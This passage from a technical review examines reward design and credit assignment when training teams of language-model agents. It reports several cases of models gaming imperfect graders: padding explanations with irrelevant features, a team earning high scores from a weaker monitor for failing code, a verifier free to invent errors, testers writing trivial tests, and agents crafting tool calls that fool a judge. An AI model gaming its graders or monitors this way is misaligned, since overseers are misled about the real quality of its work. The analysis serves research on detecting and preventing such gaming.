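*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) includes all of these measurements, but only for one model with 4 billion parameters. The model explained the decisions of an access-control program, which allows or blocks an action according to ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and earlier violations. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so software can try them all and identify exactly which features determined a decision. The true score combines the share of cited features that determined the decision with the share of determining features that the model cited.

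One flawed grader checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. Citing extra, irrelevant features never lowered that score, so the model learned to pad its explanations with them. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three decided the matter. It included all three, but the five irrelevant ones brought its true score down to about 0.55.

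| Reward used in training | Final training score | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | – | 0.731 |
| The exact score | – | 0.871 |
| Are the cited features enough? | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Did the model cite every feature that mattered? | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Did the model state the right decision? | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The last row shows the results for an outcome reward. The model stated the right decision in nearly every attempt, so most groups had no differences in reward, and 137 of the 150 updates gave it no training signal. Its true score fell by less than the measurement error. The outcome reward caused no padding here, but didn't improve the explanations.

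Other kinds of grading error did less damage. Random mistakes in reading the citations weakened learning, but using a language model to read them did no harm. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that the dangerous graders are those that over-reward something the model can learn to do. The loss from the "enough features" grader appeared in all ten replication runs and was statistically clear in seven, but its size varied a lot.

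The number of errors a grader makes is a poor guide to how much damage they do. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) used a grader that accepted certain wrong answers, and varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer. Two repairs to the grader that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart.

### A team graded by a weaker model

*Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored "Private" Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, Park's 2026 Stanford course project, applies the two-score design to a team. Three copies of Llama-3.1-8B, each with its own small set of trainable weights, solve coding problems in a shared chat that their instructions describe as private. They submit code after at most eight turns. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, monitors the team by reading the chat and the code and returning a score between 0 and 1. The monitor has no access to the tests. A separate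 program runs them and logs whether the code passes.

Park varies only the rule for dividing the monitor's score among the agents, and compares three rules. The first is a shared reward. The second is counterfactual credit, which Park calls COMA. To compute it, Park resamples one agent's contribution, holds the other agents' messages fixed, and subtracts the new score from the team's original score. The third is a grade per agent, where the monitor also scores each agent's contribution directly.

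Park trained each version and a single agent five times, each time for 240 steps on 200 problems. The table shows results on 50 problems from HumanEval+, a different set, with standard errors across the five runs.

| Rule | True pass rate | Monitor's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 0.42 ± 0.11 | 0.58 ± 0.12 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Shared reward | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.75 ± 0.02 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
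| Counterfactual credit | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.63 ± 0.03 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |
| A grade per agent | 0.48 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |

The monitor often gave high scores to failing code. One problem asks how many times a string occurs inside another, counting overlaps. The team used a built-in function that ignores overlaps, so it would count "aa" in "aaaa" twice instead of three times. The monitor scored this 0.8. It gave 0.9 to a malformed one-line answer to a problem about nested parentheses. In its explanation for scoring another failed attempt 0.8, the monitor wrote that the agents "iteratively improved their code through discussion and peer review".

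Across all the test runs, failing code scored 0.61 on average and passing code 0.73. About four in five failing programs scored at least 0.5, while very few passing programs scored below 0.5. Scoring failing code too high is the kind of error that hurt the model in the access-control experiment.

### Testing Park's claims

In the final results, the gap is 0.25 both when each agent is graded separately and when the agents share a reward, which doesn't support Park's conclusion that separate grading widens it. Both gaps are larger than the single agent's 0.16, but that 0.16 is too noisy for the difference to mean much.

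Park also says the effect grows with training, but it hardly grew between steps 120 and 240. The gap fell from 0.10 to 0.03 under counterfactual credit and from 0.31 to 0.25 under a grade per agent, so the difference between the two rules went from 0.21 to 0.22.

The smaller gap under counterfactual credit is more convincing, but some of it follows from the higher pass rate. Suppose the monitor always gave passing code a score of 0.73 and failing code a score of 0.61. A team that passed 50% of the problems would have a gap of 0.17, and one that passed 60% would have a gap of 0.08, even if neither had learned to game anything. This accounts for 0.09 of the 0.22 difference between counterfactual credit and shared reward.

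The gap can also be near zero when the monitor and the tests disagree, since low scores for passing code can offset high scores for failing code. If passing code scored 0.73 under every rule, the averages imply that failing code scored about 0.48 under counterfactual credit, 0.73 under a grade per agent, 0.77 under shared reward and 0.47 for the single agent. By this estimate, counterfactual credit still looks better than the other two team rules. The score of failing code also measures gaming better than the gap does, because it doesn't change merely when a team solves more problems.

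The most important missing result is the untrained team's. Without it, nobody can tell whether shared reward taught the agents to fool the monitor, or whether the gap was already 0.25 at the start and counterfactual credit reduced it. Park replaced the single trained agent with the original model, which would have helped to answer this, but the paper's text and table give different signs for the result.

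Park also trained a simple text classifier to predict from the chat whether an attempt's gap was large or small. It was right 67% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Park takes this as a sign that what the agents write affects how much the monitor over-rewards them. But the classifier may instead have learned to recognise hard problems, where the code fails more often and so the gap is larger.

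The project has not been peer-reviewed, and it covers only one pair of models and one kind of task. Park cautions that the size of the gaps may differ for other models or tasks. Park also reports one earlier finding as inconclusive. At step 120, agents seemed to behave differently when told that the chat was monitored, but the difference did not persist with more runs and longer training.

### Why might counterfactual credit be harder to game?

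Park's explanation is that counterfactual credit ties an agent's reward to its real effect. But the credit measures the agent's effect on the monitor's score, not on the tests, so a message that makes bad code look good also earns credit. Ben-Gal and Tong's lemma implies that counterfactual credit should eventually teach the agents to game the weak monitor, much as gaming came back in the frozen-copy version of Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment.

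The lemma doesn't strictly cover Park's version, because the agents take turns. When Park resamples an agent's contribution, the later messages that responded to the original stay fixed, so the baseline depends partly on what the agent originally wrote.

A simpler explanation is that the team trained with counterfactual credit was worse at raising the monitor's score. It reached 0.63, compared with 0.75 under shared reward. The training formula may be responsible. Park writes that each agent's credit multiplies the advantage, which the whole team shares. Taken literally, this sometimes reverses the training signal:

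| Team's advantage | Agent's effect on the monitor's score | Product | What training does to the agent's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +0.2 | +0.2 | reinforces it |
| +1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | discourages it |
| −1 | +0.2 | −0.2 | discourages it |
| −1 | −0.2 | +0.2 | reinforces it |

In below-average attempts, training would discourage messages that raised the monitor's score and reinforce messages that lowered it. That would make the monitor harder to exploit, but only by making the team worse at learning from it. The same formula would make a grade per agent work almost like shared reward, because the grades are never negative and so can't reverse an update. This might be why those two rules ended with the same gap. However, the team with counterfactual credit was clearly learning, since its pass rate on the training problems rose by 0.13, almost as much as the 0.15 under shared reward.

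Two experiments could test Park's explanation. One would train the counterfactual team until its monitor score also reached 0.75. If its gap then rose to about 0.25, the rule would only have delayed the gaming. The other would add a known flaw to the monitor, such as a bonus of 0.3 whenever the chat mentions peer review. An agent would then earn up to 0.3 in credit for mentioning peer review when its resampled message didn't. If the team learned to mention peer review, that would show that crediting agents for their real effect on the score doesn't prevent gaming.

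### An agent that stops contributing

A polished report can't raise an outcome reward, but an agent that does nothing can still receive one. Park found little sign of this. Swapping one trained agent in a team for the original model changed the monitor's score by at most 0.03. But the original model can also write code, so the swap doesn't show that every agent was contributing.

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer case in ReMA, a system with two agents that take turns on maths problems. A meta-thinking agent plans and gives instructions, and a reasoning agent carries them out. Both use the same weights and train on a shared reward.

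In one example, the pair had to count the arrangements of the letters in "ELLIPSE". The meta-thinking agent noticed that L appears twice but missed the second E, so it calculated 2,520. The reasoning agent returned a blank. The meta-thinking agent declared the task finished, and the reasoning agent then submitted 2,520 instead of the correct answer, 1,260.

Zhang and colleagues measured an agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one of its turns and recording how much the model's predictions for the next turn changed. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose briefly and then fell almost to zero, while the meta-thinking agent's grew. Accuracy on MATH500 went from 75.0% to 74.4% after training, a difference of three problems. Telling the agents not to give trivial responses raised it to 75.6%.

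Zhang and colleagues blame the laziness more on the training formula than on the outcome reward. The formula divides a run's updates by its number of turns, so each turn in a successful two-turn run gets a weight of 1/2, compared with 1/6 in a six-turn run. Lazy runs had fewer turns early in training, so their successes got stronger reinforcement per turn. Dividing by fewer turns also gives short failed runs a larger penalty per turn, although Zhang and colleagues claim the penalty is smaller. The formula therefore favours short runs only when they succeed, so it can't fully explain why laziness spread.

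Their remedy removes the division by turns and adds a small reward for influence on the next turn, averaged over similar turns in other attempts. (The printed formula for influence has the wrong sign for this purpose, presumably by mistake.) It also lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. The agent earns reward for a restart if hiding the earlier work makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. The table gives average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks.

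| Model size | Untrained pair | Trained single agent | Pair trained with ReMA | Pair trained with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 30.6% | 45.7% | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| 7 billion | 50.2% | 55.1% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| 14 billion | 55.4% | 58.1% | 57.2% | 62.5% |

Ordinary ReMA training helped on average, but a single trained agent did better at every model size. With the remedy, the pair did better than the single agent. Each part of the remedy seems to matter, because the 7-billion-parameter pair's average on four benchmarks fell from 50.0% to 45.0% with the division by turns put back, 43.6% without the influence reward and 47.2% without restarts. Two of these benchmarks are small, so a few problems can move the averages noticeably. The comparison with ReMA is also uneven, because the pair with the remedy first trained on worked examples of restarting.

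The influence reward is a branch reward, but it measures the effect on the next message rather than on the team's score, so it isn't counterfactual credit in the sense used here. A wrong message that misleads the other agent also has a lot of influence. Zhang and colleagues gave this reward a weight of only 0.1, which limits the damage if agents learn to exploit it.

Zhang and colleagues also tried grading each turn with a learned step grader, and training collapsed after about 30 steps. They attribute this to reward hacking, but the unusual way they added the grade could have caused the collapse even if the agents never gamed the grader. Policy-gradient code typically multiplies the advantage by a ratio that starts near 1 and measures how much the model has changed since it wrote the text. To prevent large updates, the code stops reinforcing successful text once the ratio passes a limit,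 often 1.2. Zhang and colleagues added the grade to this ratio. A grade of 0.8 would push it to about 1.8, so well-graded turns in successful runs would get no reinforcement, while those in failed runs would still get a penalty.

### Verifiers, tests and tool calls

A verifier that earns reward for a correct verdict can give a false reason for it. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier to list the errors in a proof and score the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier earned more reward the closer its score was to an expert's. If a proof deserved 0.5, the verifier could get full reward by giving that score and inventing an error. MarsRL's verifier is also rewarded only for its verdict, so it has the same incentive.

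Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, on expert ratings of the verifier's analyses. It checks whether the reported errors exist and justify the score, and they multiplied the verifier's reward by its rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores stayed equally accurate. This suggests that the original reward left room for invented errors. But the same meta-verifier supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so some of the gain could come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier overrates. Expert ratings of the final analyses would have been a better measure.

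In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained two models with opposing goals, one to write code and the other to write tests that expose its bugs. The tester's reward combines the share of its tests that are valid with how often they make the code fail. A reference solution checks the tests and corrects any wrong expected answers before the tests run on the code. Wang and colleagues measured the tester separately with a benchmark that multiplies the accuracy of its tests by the share of planted bugs they catch.

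When validity and failures had equal weight in the reward, a tester with 1.5 billion parameters scored 7.14. When only failures earned reward, training was unstable and the tester scored 3.94, less than the 4.35 it had reached through supervised training alone. Its reward didn't depend on predicting the right answers, because the reference solution corrected them anyway. When only validity earned reward, the tester came to write trivial tests. These were easy to pass, so the coder's training reward rose, which a developer watching only that reward would have mistaken for progress.

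Gaming is less likely when a program can check the work directly. *ExecuCritic* (2026) reports no reward hacking by a code-writing model trained with a learned critic, and suggests that tying the critic to the results of running the code may have prevented it.

There is less evidence about messages and tool calls. Zhang lists padded messages and redundant tool calls among the ways teams can game a reward, but gives no rates. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents in changing environments, describes a related case from its own training runs, also without a rate. An agent learned to put increasingly complex strings of code into its tool calls, which led the language-model judge to accept wrong results. This happened in search tasks where a successful run needs only one call that changes anything. Adding a check on the style of the calls stopped it.

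## What company reports and literature surveys show

Most experiments so far have trained two or three agents built on fairly small models. Companies run much larger teams but publish less about how they train them. In a survey of orchestration traces, Zhang names Kimi K2.5 as the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. The model, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, has about a trillion parameters and can direct up to 100 sub-agents. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run agents in parallel, and Anthropic has described sixteen copies of Claude building a C compiler together. But Zhang found that the public material on Codex and Claude Code doesn't show whether the companies train the coordination itself.

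### Why Moonshot froze the sub-agents

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes parallel-agent reinforcement learning, a method that trains only the orchestrator. The sub-agents run on fixed copies of the model from earlier in training, and the method treats their reports as observations, like the text of a web page.

Moonshot froze the sub-agents to avoid unstable training and the need to work out which agent deserves the credit, both of which are problems when all the agents are trained together. In the carmaker example, only the orchestrator gets a negative advantage for the vague briefs, and the sub-agents continue to check sources.

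The drawback is that the sub-agents can't improve. If one of them often cites the wrong page, the orchestrator receives the penalty and can only work around the problem, for example by asking a second sub-agent to check the citations. Credit is also imprecise for the orchestrator's own work, because the penalty for one bad brief is shared by the nine good ones.

Moonshot began with small sub-agents to save compute and switched to larger ones later. With the small sub-agents, an orchestrator might learn habits that better ones make unnecessary, such as checking everything twice, although it could unlearn them after the switch. If the finished model serves as both orchestrator and sub-agent after release, Wu and colleagues' objection applies, because the orchestrator trained with weaker sub-agents than the ones it now directs.

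### Bonuses for delegating and for finishing

The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The first term gives the orchestrator a bonus for creating sub-agents, the second gives it a bonus for the share of assigned subtasks that the sub-agents finish, and the last scores the solution to the whole task. Neither bonus is a branch reward in the sense used here, because the sub-agents don't train on it. But the finish bonus depends on what happens inside the branches, so it can go wrong in ways similar to a branch reward.

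Moonshot added the first bonus to prevent what it calls serial collapse, where the orchestrator stops delegating and does everything itself. This can happen even when delegation would eventually work better. Suppose the orchestrator succeeds 50% of the time alone and 40% of the time when it delegates, because its briefs are still poor. With practice, it would succeed 70% of the time when delegating. But training on the outcome alone makes delegation rarer from the start, so the orchestrator never gets that practice.

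A bonus for creating sub-agents fixes this but can lead to what Moonshot calls spurious parallelism, where the orchestrator creates many sub-agents without meaningfully dividing the task. The finish bonus is meant to remove the incentive to do this. The table continues the example with made-up bonuses of 0.2 for delegating and up to 0.2 for finishing, and assumes that sub-agents finish 90% of genuine subtasks.

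| What the orchestrator does | Outcome only | With the creation bonus | With both bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Delegates real parts of the task, before practice | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Hands out tasks that nobody can finish, then works alone | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Hands out trivial tasks, then works alone | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Delegates real parts of the task, after practice | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.08 |

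The finish bonus makes real delegation earn more than impossible tasks (0.78 against 0.70), but trivial tasks earn even more because sub-agents always finish them. An orchestrator that starts assigning trivial tasks early might never practise real delegation enough to reach the last row. The bonus could also lead an orchestrator that delegates real work to choose easy subtasks over hard ones that the answer depends on.

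How serious this is depends on what counts as finished. If a sub-agent only has to return something before it runs out of steps, the bonus doesn't depend on quality, and both carmaker branches would earn it in full. If a model judges whether the subtask succeeded, the bonus will be wrong whenever the model is. Moonshot describes the bonus both as a finish rate and as a measure of successful completion. Neither the technical report's account of the method nor the launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*, explains how the system decides that a subtask is finished, gives the weights of the two bonuses, or includes a comparison with a run that left one of them out.

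The performance term may also have weaknesses. Moonshot uses rules to score agentic tasks with checkable answers. But it also uses model graders to rate search and coding agents on qualities such as relevance and level of detail, and varies the graders' instructions to keep the model from overfitting to one set. If the swarm's training included such grades, the orchestrator could learn to tailor its output to the graders even without the bonuses.

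### Fading the bonuses out

Moonshot reduces both weights to zero over the course of training, so the orchestrator finally trains on the performance term alone. Fading the weights changes the goal early in training and restores it later, unlike potential-based shaping, which never changes it. The hope is that the orchestrator will by then delegate well enough to keep doing so when only performance is rewarded. It would in the example, because practised delegation earns 0.70 from the outcome alone, while working alone earns 0.50.

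A habit can persist after the bonus that produced it is removed, though. Training can only correct the habit if some attempts at the same question do something else. Suppose the orchestrator delegates in 99.9% of attempts by the time the bonuses reach zero, and makes eight attempts per question. Fewer than 1% of these groups of eight would include an attempt without delegation, so training would rarely correct the habit on questions that one agent would answer better alone. Reducing the bonuses more slowly would help if it let the orchestrator learn to recognise such questions while its behaviour still varied, but Moonshot's descriptions don't give the schedule.

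Moonshot's training curves show accuracy and the number of agents working in parallel rising together. Since the bonuses were shrinking, something else must have caused the orchestrator to delegate more. Training may have reinforced delegation because it improved the answers. Moonshot also encouraged delegation by building training tasks that are hard to complete in sequence, such as searching many independent sources or downloading large numbers of files, and by changing how the system counts steps.

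### Critical Steps

A run has a limited number of steps, and a single agent uses one for each action. For the swarm, Moonshot counts only the steps that lie on the longest path through the run:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\Big)$$

In each stage $t$, the orchestrator takes $S_{\text{main}}$ steps, usually one, and may start a group of sub-agents. The stage's critical steps are the orchestrator's steps plus those of the sub-agent that takes the most steps. Suppose the orchestrator delegates in one step, three sub-agents take 10, 4 and 4 steps, and the orchestrator writes the answer in one more step. The run uses 1 + 10 + 1 = 12 critical steps. The same work in sequence would take 2 + 10 + 4 + 4 = 20 steps.

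| Branches | Critical steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 4 and 4 steps | 12 | 20 |
| The long branch split in two: 5, 5, 4 and 4 | 7 | 20 |
| 10, 4 and 4, plus nine useless branches of 10 | 12 | 110 |

An orchestrator with a limit of 15 critical steps would run out before it could answer if it did all 20 steps alone. The performance term therefore rewards delegation even after the bonuses have gone. Moonshot says the limit is meant to be a bottleneck that makes sequential work impractical. The limit also discourages both tricks in the earlier table, because an orchestrator that hands out empty or trivial tasks still has to do the real work within the limit.

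Counting critical steps doesn't discourage waste that runs in parallel with useful work. In the last row, nine useless branches multiply the total work by more than five but leave the critical steps unchanged. Moonshot correctly points out that extra subtasks bring little benefit under this measure, but the measure doesn't penalize them either. A separate reward for using fewer tokens, which Moonshot mentions as part of its general training, could discourage this waste if it also covered the sub-agents' tokens.

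A fixed limit can also have side effects. When Moonshot trained single models with strict token budgets, the models often kept their reasoning short even when later given a larger budget. To address this, Moonshot alternated between training with and without the budget, which cut output by 25–30% with little loss of accuracy. A strict limit on critical steps might similarly lead an orchestrator to write many shallow briefs when a task needs one long investigation.

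### What the swarm's scores show

Moonshot reports that a single agent needed 3 to 4.5 times as many critical steps as the swarm to reach the same performance on wide searches, and up to 4.5 times as much running time. The orchestrator trained under a limit on critical steps, so one would expect the largest gain there. Accuracy improved less. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, the April 2026 launch post for the next version, gives results for both versions.

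| Benchmark | Model | One agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | K2.5 | 74.9% | 78.4% |
| BrowseComp | K2.6 | 83.2% | 86.3% |
| WideSearch | K2.5 | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| WideSearch | K2.6 | 80.8% | not reported |

A single K2.5 agent scored 60.6% on BrowseComp when it couldn't clear old material from its context, and 74.9% when it could. The swarm scored 78.4%. Much of the swarm's advantage over the first score may therefore come from being able to search without filling one context. The swarm probably also did more work in total, since each sub-agent could take up to 100 steps.

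K2.6 can direct 300 sub-agents over 4,000 steps, three times as many sub-agents as K2.5. Its swarm scored 7.9 points higher than K2.5's on BrowseComp, but its single agent improved by 8.3 points, so better orchestration may not have contributed to the swarm's gain. On WideSearch, a single K2.6 agent outscored the K2.5 swarm, although it had help clearing its context, which the single K2.5 agent did not. In July, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reported 91.2% on BrowseComp without mentioning a swarm, and 90.4% when the model kept everything in a million-token context.

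None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the bonuses. That would require training a second K2.5 orchestrator on the performance term alone, with the same tasks, sub-agents and step limit. The launch posts for K2.6 and K3 don't describe how Moonshot trained their orchestrators, so they don't show whether the company kept the bonuses. The K3 post leaves training details to a separate technical report.

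Kimi K2.5 is therefore good evidence that a company can train a large orchestrator without rewarding its sub-agents, but weak evidence that sub-agents shouldn't be rewarded. Moonshot chose to freeze the sub-agents and, in describing its method, reports no attempt to train them.

### Other signals for the orchestrator

Research systems have tried more targeted ways to train an orchestrator. Zhang lists ParaManager, Puppeteer and HALO as methods that directly study rewards and orchestration but offer only indirect evidence on credit assignment. *E³-Orch* addresses credit assignment more directly by forking runs at single decisions. Its reward also accounts for resources in a way that Moonshot's step count doesn't, so nine useless branches would lower it.

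*Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, from October 2026, takes its signal from the sub-agents. In its system, POrchestra, a sub-agent that gets stuck can pause and send the orchestrator its status, a request and evidence for the request. It might ask for a clearer goal, another tool or more steps. The orchestrator can then stop the sub-agent, or change its brief and let it keep its progress.

This matters for speed as well as for training. The paper proves a bound for systems where the orchestrator can only step in after a sub-agent finishes. If a sub-agent runs for at least $H$ steps and a problem is equally likely to arise at any point, the chance that help comes within δ steps of the problem is at most δ/$H$. For a run of 50 steps and a window of 5, that is at most 10%.

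The training method then turns these requests into lessons for the orchestrator:

1. The model that serves as the orchestrator reads an earlier decision, the sub-agent's work that followed and the feedback. It judges whether the decision caused the problem. An ambiguous goal counts against the orchestrator, but a user who changes the request halfway through does not.
2. If the decision was at fault, the model writes a short suggestion for improving it.
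3. The system shows the model the original situation again with the suggestion added. With this help, the model serves as a teacher.
4. Training moves the orchestrator's ordinary choices, made without the suggestion, closer to the teacher's.

The method also trains on the final reward, by giving more weight to decisions from runs that scored well.

In the carmaker case, suppose B's sub-agent finds both a worldwide and a domestic figure and asks which one to report. The suggestion might be to name the market whenever two figures are to be compared. Training would then make the orchestrator more likely to write a complete brief, with no need to rerun the task with other briefs. Neither Kimi's bonuses nor a local grade would have revealed the problem. But the method depends on the sub-agent asking. In the original example, each sub-agent found one good figure and returned it without raising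 any doubt, so its feedback would have given the orchestrator little to learn from.

The suggestions are also a model's opinions, not measurements of what affects the result. If sub-agents often ask for more steps, the orchestrator may learn to grant large budgets by default, which would reduce requests whether or not the answers improved. But the sub-agents have no incentive to make strategic requests, because the method trains only the orchestrator.

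POrchestra raised success by an average of 9.1% over the strongest alternative across three benchmarks in research, digital assistance and software engineering. With the training method added, a small orchestrator did 10.0% better than under existing training methods. The wording suggests these are relative gains, in which case a 10% gain would raise a 40% success rate to 44%. The 10.0% figure combines the effects of the new training signal and the ability to revise a brief mid-run, so it doesn't show how much the signal contributed.

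### Which rewards researchers use

Zhang's survey covers work up to 4 May 2026. Of its 84 entries, 42 are reinforcement-learning methods. The rest include benchmarks, older multi-agent theory and six industrial cases. Zhang assigned a type of reward to 51 entries:

| Main type of reward | Entries |
|---|---|
| A mixture of types | 15 |
| Shared by the team | 10 |
| For orchestration | 7 |
| From a verifier | 6 |
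| For an individual agent | 4 |
| From a debate | 4 |
| For a role | 3 |
| For steps in the process | 2 |

Mixtures are the most common choice, so their weights matter. Zhang calls the choice of weights an unanswered question, and the experiments on teams did little to answer it. The one clear test, in *COLLATOR*, showed that accuracy can depend heavily on a weight. A developer who copies a published mixture therefore can't assume that its weights suit another team, or even that they were the best for the original team.

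Zhang also tagged the smallest unit that each method rewards or credits. The unit was an agent in 23 entries, a role in 10, the orchestrator in 8, a turn in 5 and a message in only 2. Only one of those last two, C3, estimates a message's counterfactual effect, so the favourable results for that kind of credit come from a very small literature.

The survey divides the orchestrator's job into five decisions: when to create a sub-agent, whom to delegate to, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. Zhang found no method that explicitly trains the decision to stop. An orchestrator does learn something about stopping from an outcome reward, since it will often be wrong if it answers too early. But the reward doesn't show whether another search would have changed a wrong answer, or whether the last five searches were unnecessary.

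These counts cover only Zhang's collection. One researcher selected the entries, read them and assigned the tags, and no one else checked the work. The survey also treats company material separately from experiments. It relies on product documentation for what a system can do, and on technical reports for how training works only where they disclose it. This rule is sensible for Kimi, because the figure of 300 sub-agents comes from Moonshot and no one has independently tested a reward at that scale.

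### How well papers support their claims about credit

Zhang's other survey, on credit assignment, now covers 69 papers up to 31 July 2026, chosen from 92 candidates. Two researchers independently read the full text of 42 of them and recorded which of six difficulties each method is meant to address. They agreed on 223 of 252 judgements (88.5%).

| Difficulty | Papers that address it, of 42 |
|---|---|
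| Nobody can easily check whether a step was right | 32 |
| The same text can lead to different results, because something outside it has changed | 24 |
| Tokens, tool calls and messages aren't comparable units | 20 |
| The system can't replay the situation exactly | 19 |
| The record leaves out information that affected the result | 10 |
| One agent's action changes what the others do | 7 |

Only four of the 42 papers study systems with several agents, which largely explains the low count in the last row. Still, the difficulty most specific to teams has had the least attention. A paper counts toward a difficulty if its method tries to address it, whether or not the method works. Zhang cautions that the 42 papers aren't a random sample.

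The survey also includes an audit of what papers report: what they compare their method with, whether the methods compared had the same budget, what resources the method needs to run, and how uncertain the results are. Zhang deliberately doesn't rank the methods, because the papers' tasks and models differ too much. The audit's questions are also useful for judging the experiments on teams. By those criteria, for example, C3's result on MATH500 is better supported than CCPO's.

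### When the record can't settle the question

One of the survey's results shows a limit on what any grader can learn from a written record of a run. Suppose a database comes in two equally common versions, and a sub-agent can search it with tool X or tool Y. The sub-agent sees the version, always uses X on version 1 and Y on version 2, and succeeds every time. The saved record includes the tool and the result but not the version.

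Two different worlds would produce exactly this record:

| | X on version 1 | Y on version 1 | X on version 2 | Y on version 2 | Average of X minus average of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | works | fails | works | works | +0.5 |
| World B | works | works | fails | works | −0.5 |

The sub-agent tries only the first and last combinations, and both work in either world. X is the better tool overall in world A, and Y is better in world B. Even a million more records wouldn't show which world is the real one, so a grader that reads them can't determine whether choosing X deserves positive or negative credit. To find out, the system has to restore a situation, including the version, and try the other tool.

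Zhang also proves that if the system restores everything that matters and runs both alternatives under the same conditions, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the credit. As in the carmaker case, this credit is relative to a particular replacement. Zhang therefore proposes that each paper state what it replaces, what it uses instead and how it restores the situation.

Restoring the situation is hard even when no website is involved. Feeding a model its earlier text again doesn't recreate its exact internal state, and Zhang cites work by Matteson (2026) showing that this adds noise to the credit. The survey recommends measuring the noise by repeating branches that should be identical. If two such branches differ in score by 0.1 on average, a developer can learn almost nothing from a single comparison that gives a message a credit of 0.05.

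Most local grades come from graders that read a run without replaying it. Zhang recommends checking these grades against replays, as Chen, Sun and colleagues did for a learned critic's grades.
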